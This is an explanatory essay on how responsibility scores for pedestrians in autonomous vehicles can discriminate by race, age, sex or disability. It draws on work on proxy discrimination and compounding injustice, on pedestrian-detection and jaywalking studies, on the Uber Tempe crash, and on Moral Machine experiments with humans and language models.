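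Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, ask why a feature is useful for prediction. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to give African Americans better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because many members have a family history of these cancers. If the software also knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably no longer help predict claims, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the applicants charged more are Black, because it would predict claims equally well if the software took race into account.

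By this test, crossing away is not a proxy for membership of G if the software is meant to predict who is liable. 12% of flagged trips in G and 44% in H are blameworthy, while no unflagged trips are blameworthy in either group. The signal predicts liability within each group, so its usefulness does not come from revealing the group.

The result would be different if the software learned from past decisions by insurance adjusters who were quicker to blame members of G. A pedestrian's home district might then predict blame only because it was correlated with membership in G.

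| Definition | Is crossing away a proxy for membership of G? |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes, but a weak one |
| Datta and colleagues | Only if the threshold for association is very low |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Only if we label it as one |
| Prince and Schwarcz | No, if the software predicts actual liability |

Tschantz gives other cases in which the definitions disagree. A test for the gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia correlates with race, but it seems odd to say a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is using a proxy for race. Conversely, an employer who wants to avoid healthcare costs might hire people who are willing to gather shopping carts. This willingness predicts low costs because both result from good health, but neither causes the other, so Kilbertus and colleagues' definition would not count it as a proxy. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is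 correct. He thinks anyone trying to eliminate proxy discrimination as such would either adopt an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

### When the stronger proxy is the remedy

The invented figures show a danger in judging features by how well they reveal a trait. On the measure of association that Datta and colleagues use, crossing away scores 0.013 as a proxy for group membership, while sparse crossings score 0.067, about five times as much. An auditor who removed the strongest proxies first would therefore remove the data on sparse crossings and keep the signal that is wrong about G 88% of the time.

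*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on a variable's proxy power. A cap between 0.013 and 0.067 would have the same perverse effect here, unless it made an exception for features that correct a score. The human judge in Datta and colleagues' framework could make that exception, because the software would use crossing distance only to excuse people.

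A signal that is only a weak proxy for a protected trait can still cause great injustice to one group, and a strong proxy can help prevent such injustice. The strength of the proxy is therefore less useful for judging a responsibility score than how the trait came to be associated with the score and whether the people the score flags are really liable.

### Three routes from trait to score

A responsibility score can correlate with a protected trait in three main ways: the system misperceives some groups, circumstances push some groups into the conduct, or groups differ in what they freely choose to do. Each could produce the same flag rates.

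| Route | What happens in the city | Flagged (G, H) | Liable (G, H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Crossings are near for everyone. Both groups cross away on 18% of trips, but the software wrongly records another 16% for G | 34%, 18% | 18%, 18% |
| Circumstances | Crossings are sparse on more of G's trips, as in the original example | 34%, 18% | 4%, 8% |
| Free choice | Crossings are near for everyone, and members of G choose to ignore them more often | 34%, 18% | 34%, 18% |

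An auditor who saw only the flag rates could not tell whether the software was treating G fairly. More data would often help. A map, for example, would show where crossings are sparse. But Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even complete statistics about the trait, features, outcome and prediction cannot always show whether the trait influences a prediction through an unacceptable path, because different causal graphs can produce identical statistics.

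A person should not be held liable for something the software wrongly recorded them as doing. Suppose a vehicle's cameras detect members of G half a second late, so someone who walked out steadily appears to have darted into the road. That person is no more responsible for darting out than if the software had confused them with another pedestrian who did. The remedy is to improve detection, or to ignore the signal until detection improves.

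A person is not liable for crossing the road away from a crossing if circumstances left them no reasonable alternative. Whether they had one depends on the trip, so members of G and H who ignore a crossing ten metres away are equally liable, and members of either group who cross where crossings are sparse are equally blameless. Circumstances can also reduce liability without removing it, for example when the detour is long but still reasonable.

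A correlation with a protected trait does not excuse conduct that people freely chose. If people in their twenties cross on red twice as often as people in their sixties at the same junctions, simply because they are more impatient, the software will flag more young adults, but those who crossed could have waited. However, the group's average is not evidence of what any particular member did. If a 25-year-old's movements are ambiguous, the software must not treat him as reckless because other 25-year-olds often are.

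It can be hard to tell free choice from circumstances. The young adults may look impatient because more of them have jobs that dock their pay for lateness. Designers who classify a difference as free choice should have evidence that the groups faced similar alternatives, not just that nobody forced anyone to cross.

### Compounding injustice

Circumstances often result from past injustice. Suppose the city built fewer crossings in G's neighbourhoods because its officials cared less about their residents. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that we have a reason not to compound such an injustice. Someone compounds an injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and so worsen or entrench the harm.

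In one of Hellman's examples, a life insurer charges Amy a higher premium because she is a victim of domestic abuse, and victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so the abuse also costs her money. In another, an employer rejects Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school did not teach. The employer is responding to her lack of skills, not to the injustice that caused it, but Hellman thinks rejecting her for that reason is enough to make the employer partly responsible for deepening the injustice.

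Hellman also distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice whose effects appear in accurate data. If managers give women lower ratings than men for equally good work, the ratings are wrong, and better measurement would help. If a school left Aliyah without skills, an accurate test will show that she lacks them. The first kind of injustice is one cause of misperception. The second is one cause of unequal circumstances, such as the shortage of crossings in G's neighbourhoods, which even a perfect camera would not fix.

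If the detour to the nearest crossing is unreasonable, a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere is not liable, and designers do not need Hellman's principle to excuse her. The principle matters more when she is liable to some degree. Suppose the nearest crossing is 100 metres away in G's neighbourhood and 20 metres away in H's, and both distances are reasonable. A healthy adult who crosses elsewhere is responsible in both neighbourhoods, but the city's neglect made the mistake more tempting in G's, so Hellman's principle gives designers a reason to assign less responsibility there.

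In another respect, the theory of liability protects more people than Hellman's argument does. If a river puts the nearest crossing far away, a pedestrian has no better options than if her city's neglect had done so. Hellman limits her argument to injustice, although she leaves open whether we should also avoid compounding misfortune. She discusses Brett, who grew up in a family of criminals, and asks whether a parole board should count this against him because it predicts reoffending.

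Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh hers. A person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner became abusive because he was a victim himself. In traffic, the competing reason is usually the safety of the person who would bear the risk instead. In a segregated neighbourhood, a bystander on the pavement probably also belongs to G and has also lived with too few crossings. Moving the risk from the pedestrian to the bystander would then not help G as a group.

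Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He thinks other concerns explain Hellman's examples. One is that we should avoid making things worse for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, whether or not anyone wronged them. Another is that the insurer who uses Amy's abuse to set her premium may seem to accept the abuse as just another fact about the market.

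Eidelson tests this explanation with a prison that uses a personality test to decide whom to release early. One prisoner fails because being abused as a child made him more likely to be violent. The prison cares only about the risk of violence, and the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. He thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as it owes anyone equally badly off, equally responsible for their circumstances and equally dangerous. Crossing the street away from a marked crossing resembles the personality test, because stepping into traffic would be dangerous even in a city with fairly placed crossings.

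Eidelson has a different objection to accurate predictions that disadvantage one group. Inequality that follows race or sex encourages stereotypes, concentrates disadvantage in certain neighbourhoods and limits the opportunities of people who live there, and accurate selection can reinforce it. The objection concerns future effects on society, so it applies even where nobody wronged the individual. A single unavoidable crash would contribute very little to this inequality. The objection might matter more if vehicles used responsibility scores in ordinary driving and left slightly less room for pedestrians in G's neighbourhoods on millions of trips.

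Hellman replied to Eidelson that she still sees a distinct wrong and that their intuitions may differ. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the duty not to compound injustice illegitimately draws some of its appeal from a related "proportionality duty".

The dispute matters less for responsibility scores than for hiring. Aliyah lacks the skills whatever the cause, but a pedestrian's responsibility depends on the alternatives that other people left her. A designer who assesses those alternatives properly has already taken much of the injustice into account. Hellman and Eidelson could both accept the rest as a reason for leniency in borderline cases, though on different grounds.

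### Equal flags, equal errors and accurate liability

The simplest test of fairness requires the software to flag both groups equally often. Another test, called equalised odds, requires it to wrongly flag the same share of each group's blameless trips and miss the same share of each group's blameworthy ones. Both tests differ from the aim of flagging everyone who is liable and no one else. The table gives the results of four rules for the original city.

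| Rule | Trips flagged (G, H) | Blameless trips flagged (G, H) | Blameworthy trips missed (G, H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every crossing away | 34%, 18% | 31%, 11% | 0%, 0% |
| Flag it only where a crossing is near | 4%, 8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Same, but ignore half of H's flags | 4%, 4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 50% |
| Flag every crossing away, and add random flags for H | 34%, 37% | 31%, 31% | 0%, 0% |

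Flagging people only where a crossing is near is perfectly accurate, but it flags H twice as often as G. To equalise the flag rates, the designer must excuse half of H's blameworthy crossings or flag some of G's blameless trips. Adding random flags for H equalises the error rates but makes the software worse, because it helps nobody in G and exposes many blameless members of H to extra risk.

Software that makes no mistakes can assess liability accurately and have equal error rates across groups. Real software makes some mistakes, however, and Kilbertus and colleagues cite a result that an imperfect predictor cannot have both equalised odds and calibration unless the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome. Equalised odds means that error rates are equal across groups, and calibration means that a given score is equally reliable in each group.

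Suppose the software catches every blameworthy crossing but also flags 2% of each group's blameless trips. The error rates are equal, but 32% of the flags against G are wrong, compared with 19% of those against H. G makes fewer blameworthy crossings, so mistakes make up a larger share of the flags against it. To make 20% of the flags wrong in both groups, the software would have to flag about 1% of G's blameless trips and 2% of H's.

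Eidelson points out that disadvantaged groups usually face the opposite problem. If a group actually has more bad outcomes, perhaps because of past injustice, its members will also more often have the characteristics that predict those outcomes. An algorithm designed to maximize accuracy will therefore wrongly predict bad outcomes more often for that group and wrongly predict good outcomes more often for others, even if its predictions are equally reliable for all of them.

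A blameless pedestrian benefits from a low error rate because it determines her chance of being wrongly flagged. Someone deciding whether to act on a flag needs calibrated scores to know how likely the flag is to be correct. Equal flag rates are a poor goal for responsibility scores because groups can differ in how often their members are liable. But a large gap is still a good reason to investigate, and in this city it would have led an auditor to the missing crossings.

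### Why deleting the trait does not work

Deleting group membership from the data would not change any of the figures in the original example, because the signal never used it. The signal is associated with group membership because of where the crossings are.

Deletion can also fail when software learns a score from examples, because the software may reconstruct the trait from other features. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this is inevitable when the trait helps to predict the outcome and no acceptable feature captures the same information more directly. They distinguish three cases:

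- Causal: the trait itself causes the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is an example, and an insurer's software that could not use a genetic test might use visits to a support group's website.
- Opaque: the trait predicts something that is hard to measure. Girls tend to drive more carefully than boys, so software without data on sex or on how carefully people drive may look for signs of sex.
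- Indirect: the trait predicts something measurable that is missing from the data. If a job requires height, software that has data on neither height nor sex might use applicants' Netflix viewing habits to infer their sex.

The missing crossing data could cause indirect proxy discrimination. If software learned from accurate judgements of liability but had no data on how far away the crossings were, signs that someone belonged to G would help it identify people with a good excuse. Adding crossing distance would remove that reason to infer group membership. For opaque cases, Prince and Schwarcz suggest that car sensors may eventually replace sex as evidence of careful driving.

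Replacing one feature with another can also reproduce the original problem. Hellman imagines Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using salary and lets an algorithm find other predictors, and it selects credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all of these too. In traffic, if Remy and colleagues' 2026 responsibility model were extended to pedestrians, it would have no data on their age but would still use their walking speed, which can indicate age.

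Tschantz describes a way to check for such substitutes. The developer trains the model twice, with and without the trait, and compares how much it relies on the suspect feature. If the model relies on walking speed much less when age is among its inputs, walking speed was probably standing in for age. The test can mislead because some methods split the weight between any two features that predict equally well. One such method would cut a feature's weight from 1 to 0.5 whichever of the two was the proxy.

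Such checks require data on the trait, so deleting that data everywhere would make discrimination harder to detect. Developers can keep it out of the vehicle and still use it for testing. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) presents cryptography as part of the solution, since it lets developers train and check a model on encrypted trait data without seeing anyone's traits.

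### What causal correction can and cannot do

Causal correction deals with how a trait or its proxy affects the score. CARGO and the measure from George and colleagues instead estimate how one person's movement affects others. Kilbertus and colleagues give a procedure for removing the influence of a chosen proxy, which is simple when all the relationships are linear.

Applied to crossings, let A be the trait, D the distance to the nearest crossing and X a measure of how far a pedestrian's behaviour departs from using marked crossings. Suppose that X = αA + βD + N, where N stands for other causes, and that the score is R = λ_D·D + λ_X·X. If someone sets the distance to d, the score becomes

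R = (λ_D + λ_X·β)·d + λ_X·(αA + N).

Distance stops affecting the score when λ_D = −λ_X·β, because the direct effect of D then cancels its effect through X. Suppose λ_X is 1 and each extra 100 metres raises X by 0.2. The corrected score is then X minus 0.2 for every 100 metres of distance. A pedestrian with an X of 0.7 who is 300 metres from a crossing scores 0.1, and one with an X of 0.3 at 50 metres scores 0.2. Before the correction, the first pedestrian looked much more responsible. The software needs the crossing distance to make this correction, so deleting D as a suspected proxy would leave its influence on X in the score.

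The procedure removes only the influence that passes through the chosen proxy. The term αA remains, so the trait can still affect the score in other ways. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as the "benevolent viewpoint", under which every path from the trait to the decision is acceptable unless it goes through a proxy. Under the "skeptic viewpoint", every path is a problem unless it goes through a resolving variable. Choosing between these viewpoints and choosing which variables to label are both moral decisions.

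The correction also depends on having the right graph. Kilbertus later warns that an unmeasured common cause can make a system unfair even if it looks fair under the assumed graph, and he develops tools to estimate how much this could matter. For example, busy shopping streets may have both more crossings and more people in a hurry. An analyst who ignored the hurry would underestimate how much a long detour leads people to cross elsewhere, and the correction would be too small.

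The correction also cannot fix a faulty observation. If the cameras wrongly record someone as darting into the road, X is wrong before the calculation begins. Even with perfect data, the correction subtracts the average effect of distance, while liability depends on what a particular person could reasonably have done. At 50 metres from a crossing, a jogger and a man who walks with pain would both get an allowance of 0.1. To treat them differently, the software would have to use information about his disability.

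## How road behaviour, detection and moral judgement vary with protected traits

In the invented city, the software flagged group G more often because more of the group's trips were along routes with few crossings. Evidence from the United States, most of it indirect, suggests a similar pattern in real cities.

### Access to safe crossings

*Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) examined pedestrian deaths and injuries from 2009 to 2022 and police records of jaywalking stops from 2018 to 2022. Jaywalking means crossing a road illegally, usually away from a crossing or against a signal. Black pedestrians died at several times the rate of white pedestrians, and lower-income neighbourhoods also fared worse. Santos and colleagues think street design is the likely cause, because wide main roads with few crosswalks encourage people to cross between junctions, particularly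 in neighbourhoods that have had little investment. They recommend collecting more data on street design, so this explanation is still partly an inference.

Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, cite a 2024 report in which census tracts with a median household income below $15,000 had nearly five times the pedestrian death rate of high-income areas. People in poorer areas walk more, and researchers also point to missing crosswalks, pedestrian signals and street lights. But racial and income gaps often remain after researchers adjust for infrastructure and exposure to traffic.

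A map would also not show who can reach a crossing. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses 8,883 judgements by people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or mobility scooters. They looked at 50 photographs of pavement barriers and reported whether they could get past. They answered "no" 38% of the time and "unsure" 12% of the time. These rates do not apply to ordinary pavements, because the photographs all showed barriers. People who used the same kind of aid often disagreed. At least 80% of them gave the same answer in only 36 of the 260 combinations of photograph and aid. Recognising a wheelchair would therefore not be enough for software to determine whether its user could have stayed on the pavement.

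A rule that counts anyone in the road on red would count the man with the walking frame, and would probably count older people more often than others. Haddad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which older adults were more likely to start crossing on green and finish on red, probably because they walk more slowly. As an invented example, suppose a road is 15 metres wide and the light turns red 15 seconds after someone sets out. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second reaches the far kerb with 2.5 seconds to spare, while a person walking at 0.8 metres per second is still 3 metres short when the light changes. Yet recent American studies have generally found that older people break crossing rules no more often than others.

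### Who breaks crossing rules

Haddad and colleagues provide some of the most detailed data on who crosses unlawfully. In 2024 they filmed two junctions in Austin, Texas, for almost 1,300 hours. Research assistants watched the footage and recorded each pedestrian's apparent sex, age and skin tone, and visible signs of housing insecurity, such as layered clothing or several bags. The researchers counted a crossing as unlawful if the pedestrian stepped off against the signal or crossed in a prohibited place, but not if the pedestrian only finished late. The table covers the 17,251 crossings with complete data. Its last column gives the share of encounters with a vehicle in which the driver did not yield.

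| Pedestrians | Crossings | Broke a crossing rule | Driver failed to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 13,784 | 8.2% | 12.5% |
| Medium skin | 2,222 | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Dark skin | 1,245 | 11.5% | 16.9% |
| Aged about 18 to 40 | 14,839 | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Over 40 | 2,373 | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| Signs of housing insecurity | 275 | 21.1% | 39.7% |

After adjusting for sex, time of day and other factors, Haddad and colleagues estimate that people with dark skin were 50% more likely than people with light skin to break a rule, and that people with medium skin were 13% less likely. Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the gap between people with dark and light skin shrank to 7%. Age made no significant difference.

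Crossing distance is a less obvious explanation here than in a comparison of neighbourhoods, since everyone used the same two junctions. But the statistical model does not adjust for which junction a person used, and the two could differ in layout and in who walks there. Haddad and colleagues suggest that experience of discrimination may encourage risk-taking, and that some people may avoid marked crossings to stay away from the police. The video provides no way to test either idea, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from circumstances rather than free choice. More than 88% of the people with dark skin followed the rules, so the group average is a very poor guide to what any one of them did.

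The study has other limits. One junction was by a university campus, the assistants guessed people's traits from a distance, and the figure of 39.7% for people with signs of housing insecurity comes from only 58 encounters.

The most useful finding for responsibility scores may be that unlawful crossings seldom endangered anyone. Only 8.2% of the 1,404 unlawful crossings (about 115) involved a vehicle, compared with 16.7% of the lawful ones. People seem to have broken the rules mostly when no car was near. Software trained on all unlawful crossings would therefore learn mainly from harmless ones.

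### Whether drivers yield

In the field experiment reported in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015), three Black and three white men acted as pedestrians waiting to cross. They wore identical clothing and crossed at the same place, according to NITC, an American transport research programme. Over 88 trials involving 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men, and the Black men waited 32% longer. Dress and location can't explain these differences, but with only three men in each group, individual differences in manner could have affected the result.

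A follow-up included women and compared two types of crosswalk. According to TREC's *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, drivers rarely stopped for anyone at an unmarked crosswalk, and their behaviour differed little by the pedestrian's race or sex. This is consistent with the first experiment, because drivers who stop for almost nobody have little opportunity to discriminate.

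Haddad and colleagues also cite field experiments by Coughenour and colleagues as evidence of racial bias among drivers. In their own Austin data, drivers were 22% more likely to fail to yield to people with medium or dark skin than to people with light skin, after adjusting for whether the pedestrian had broken a rule. Drivers were also 85% more likely to fail to yield to people over 40 than to younger people, and Haddad and colleagues think this may be because drivers lose patience with slower walkers. The study was observational, so the groups may have differed in ways the assistants did not record, such as how far they stood from the kerb. Still, its finding on race agrees with the Portland experiment, and its data come from ordinary crossings rather than staged ones.

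Drivers' racial bias in yielding to pedestrians could affect a responsibility score even if the software had no data on race. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that people who wait longer to cross may grow impatient and take more risks. The software would then count the risky crossing against the pedestrian without accounting for the drivers who had not stopped.

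The problem would be worse if a developer extended Remy and colleagues' model to pedestrians. The model learns from who usually gives way, and drivers yield less often to older pedestrians. If it were trained on recordings like those from Austin, it could therefore assign older pedestrians more of the responsibility for avoiding a crash.

### Why jaywalking tickets make poor training data

Official records of jaywalking reflect whom police stop as well as who jaywalks, though a developer might prefer them because an officer has already identified someone as breaking the law. Streetsblog (2024) reported that more than nine in ten people ticketed for jaywalking in New York City were Black or Hispanic. The New York City Council describes the violations as "rarely enforced", which leaves officers a great deal of discretion. Haddad and colleagues cite figures showing that Black people received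 32% of jaywalking citations in Los Angeles but made up 9% of residents. They also cite research in which Black pedestrians were up to 4.5 times as likely as white pedestrians to be stopped for the same behaviour.

Police bias could distort training data, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two groups break crossing rules 82 and 115 times per 1,000 crossings, the Austin rates for people with light and dark skin. Police stop 1% of the rule-breakers in the first group and 4.5% in the second. If each group makes 100,000 crossings, police will record 82 stops in the first group and about 518 in the second. The second group breaks the rules 1.4 times as often but appears in the records 6.3 times as often. The example combines figures from different cities and uses the highest estimate of police bias, so the real distortion may well be smaller, but more data of the same kind would not reduce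 it.

The records would be inadequate even if officers stopped everyone equally. A ticket for crossing between junctions does not show whether a vehicle was coming, whether the nearest crossing was usable or whether the person was running from someone. Software trained on them would also treat the many people who jaywalked without getting a ticket as examples of good conduct.

Jaywalking laws have also changed. A 2022 California law limits enforcement to crossings that create an immediate hazard, and New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. The same crossing could therefore be an offence in older data but not in newer data. California tickets issued since the reform should reflect dangerous conduct more closely, but officers still decide where to patrol and what counts as a hazard.

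Streetsblog reports that there is little research so far on whether decriminalisation makes streets more dangerous, as its opponents feared it would. In Virginia, which changed its law in late 2020, state data tracked by the advocacy group America Walks showed no measurable effect on pedestrian safety. This suggests that ticketing was not preventing many crashes, though crossing between junctions may still be dangerous.

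Developers would do better to label video of crossings directly. An annotator can record when a person stepped off the kerb, whether a vehicle had to brake and where the nearest usable crossing was. Annotators can also be biased, but a second annotator can check the same footage, which is impossible with a street encounter that only one officer saw.

### Whom detectors miss

A vehicle can assign responsibility only to people its software has detected. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compares 24 leading detectors, all of which missed children more often than adults. Their miss rates for men and women did not differ significantly. At about the same time, Wilson and colleagues reported that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin, but they tested only two general-purpose object detectors, on a single dataset.

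Later work confirmed the result for children, but the skin-tone result was harder to reproduce. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. On average, the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap between dark and light skin was only 0.44 points. The gap between the sexes was 1.19 points overall, although at night the detectors missed significantly more women than men.

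The small gap for skin tone is reassuring but not conclusive. Li and colleagues measured it using 3,513 labelled people in a single American dataset, and considered only people who were clearly visible and at least 50 pixels tall. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites other research in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. So there may be a gap in poor light that does not show up in an average over all conditions.

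Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how posture affects detection by running eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, which is the usual view of someone crossing a vehicle's path. Hiding the lower body caused more misses than hiding the head or upper body. Parked cars hide an adult's legs and may hide most of a child or a wheelchair user.

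Detectors also differ widely in how many pedestrians they miss. At the lowest confidence threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% and ALFNet missed 7.2%. At the highest, Cascade R-CNN missed 10.8% and ALFNet missed 60.6%. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest differences between postures, so in this case a manufacturer would not have had to choose between accuracy and fairness.

These figures describe single camera images. A vehicle records many successive images of a person and may also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so it will miss far fewer people altogether. It may still detect some people late. None of these three studies compares people by mobility aid or tests the software that predicts where a pedestrian will go next. Even if a detector reliably finds a wheelchair user, that software could still wrongly predict that she will move like someone on foot.

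Setting a detector's confidence threshold is partly a moral choice. Detectors produce probabilities, and Chan, Dardashti and colleagues explain in *What Should AI See?* (2022) that someone must decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a detector gives a 60% probability that a patch of the image is road and 40% that it is a person. If both mistakes are equally bad, the software should classify the patch as road. If missing a person is twice as bad as braking unnecessarily, the expected loss is 0.8 for "road" and 0.6 for "person", so the software should choose "person". Chan and colleagues point out that standard software treats all mistakes as equally bad, usually without anyone having decided that it should.

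An online survey collected 5,045 proposals for these costs. The answers differed significantly between men and women, and between people who imagined themselves as passengers and those who imagined themselves outside the car. In tests, the different costs changed how reliably the software detected pedestrians at a dangerous distance. Whoever sets the costs therefore affects which pedestrians the software detects, before any planner weighs one person's risk against another's.

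A pedestrian the detector misses is worse off than one with a high responsibility score. If a seven-year-old takes Ana's place in the earlier example, with the same figures, and the detector misses her, the planner counts only Ben's risk, which is 0.02 if the vehicle goes straight and 0.20 if it swerves. The vehicle therefore goes straight, at an expected harm of 0.30 to the child. The effect is the same as holding her fully responsible, and an exemption for children can't help because the software hasn't detected her.

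### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

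The vehicle's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was not yet in its lane (Fortune, 2019). But the software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. According to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the vehicle's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely.

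An automated score could easily leave out the vehicle's responsibility for the danger. If the software began its calculation when it recognised the threat, it would record an object that entered the vehicle's path 1.2 seconds before a crash. But Herzberg had been within range of the sensors for more than four seconds before that. Because the software assumed that nobody would cross there, the vehicle lost the time it had to slow down. It could probably have avoided the harm if it had used that time, but a responsibility score would have treated the harm as unavoidable and counted her crossing against her.

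Uber said it had since made critical safety improvements, and a test vehicle from 2018 doesn't show how well current ones detect people. But the design mistake is still relevant to planners that use traffic rules to assign responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues' reachable sets contain only the places a person can lawfully go. That may be sensible for deciding who broke a rule, but a vehicle that used the same sets to predict where people will go would repeat Uber's mistake. A fair score should also start from when the sensors could first have revealed the danger, and any time the vehicle wasted after that should count against it.

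### What people chose in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world about what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each dilemma, people chose between two outcomes in which different characters died. The characters varied in age, sex, social status, fitness and number, and in whether they were crossing lawfully.

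The researchers measured how much each feature mattered by its average effect on the chance that people would spare a character. An effect of 0.5 for age means that being young instead of elderly raised this chance by 50 percentage points, averaged over the other features. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, give these approximate human values:

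| Characters whom people preferred to spare | Effect |
|---|---|
| Young over elderly | 0.5 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| High over low social status | 0.3 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 |
| Female over male | 0.1 |

People gave substantial weight to conduct, but more to age and about as much to social status. A planner that copied these preferences would fail the requirement to keep protected traits out of the decision. It would also ignore why a pedestrian crossed on red, because the dilemmas did not include that information.

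Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the experiment forced people to choose. A participant who thinks sex should be irrelevant still has to save either the man or the woman, and the analysis counts that reluctant choice as a preference. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat both lives equally, most people chose it for traits such as age, sex and status.

This is a strong objection to using the original results as a guide to what the public wants. The results may still show which way people lean when they must choose, but a manufacturer does not have to build those leanings into a vehicle. The same doubt applies to the results on lawful crossing. Some participants may have thought pedestrians who break the law should bear more risk, while others may have used the red light only to choose between two outcomes they considered equally bad. The participants were also volunteers,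 mostly from Western countries.

### What language models choose

Some experimental driving systems use language models or vision-language models to help decide what a vehicle should do. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 language models, usually 10,000 or 50,000 per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured lawful pedestrians by 0.8, about twice the human value, but favoured the young by only 0.2 and women by 0.1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured lawful pedestrians by 0.7. Other models were less consistent. GPT-3.5's preference for lawful pedestrians fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about zero in later versions. Three Claude models favoured women over men by 0.7.

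GPT-4o's choices depended heavily on conduct and little on protected traits, which seems close to what a responsibility rule requires. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, give good reasons to distrust such figures. They repeated an earlier experiment by Takemoto with Llama 2, a small model from Meta, and got nearly identical results. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed, because the model now nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Some traits had also appeared more often under one label in the original dilemmas, so a preference for a label could look like a preference for a kind of person. With balanced dilemmas, some models chose at random on several traits.

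Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models cannot be upheld. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto used the same prompts as the earlier experiment, so the criticism also applies to their figures.

The largest recent test comes from Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. He compared 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each one he calculated the distance D between its nine effects and the human ones, and found that D falls with model size S roughly as

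D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the average human choices, and size explains about half of the variation between models. Some of this trend may arise because labels affect larger models less, and Takemoto did not vary the labels. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human choices, especially among small models.

A model that is closer to average human choices, which Takemoto calls better aligned, is not necessarily fairer. Suppose a model matched people exactly on everything except age, status, fitness and sex, which it ignored. Using the rounded human values, its distance would be √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.62. A model that also shared people's preferences on those four traits would have a distance of zero. So a model gets a worse score for ignoring these traits, as a rule against discrimination requires.

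*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests whether models' explanations help to predict their behaviour, includes an answer in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, questioned whether lawfulness should matter at all. The car could hit a barrier and kill four men, including one inside the car, or swerve and kill four women, including one crossing on red. The model chose the barrier, mainly because swerving meant actively steering at people. Its answer also included a concern about "using illegal behavior to justify differential treatment in life-or-death situations". This is one answer to one dilemma, in which only one of the four women had broken the law, so it does not establish how the model usually weighs lawfulness.

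Crash dilemmas are rare, and Yoldas and colleagues tested a more ordinary decision, whether to stop for a pedestrian. They wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which someone was about to cross, then added a detail about the person, changing nothing else. Qwen-3, a small model from Alibaba, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the description did not indicate their sex, but for only 61% of women. It stopped for 10% of people described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed people and at least 99.6% of people with any other disability label. GPT-4o stopped for nearly everyone, with differences of about half a percentage point.

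Their test of vision-language models is weaker, because nobody can photograph the same scene with only the pedestrian's skin colour changed. They compared scenes in which a model itself classified the person as intending to cross and the car as needing to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classified as white and 0% of those it classified as having very dark skin. Another model, SPHINX, stopped for 20% of people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. The differences may partly reflect other features of the scenes. The very low stopping rates also suggest that these models are unfit to drive, regardless of the pedestrian's skin colour.

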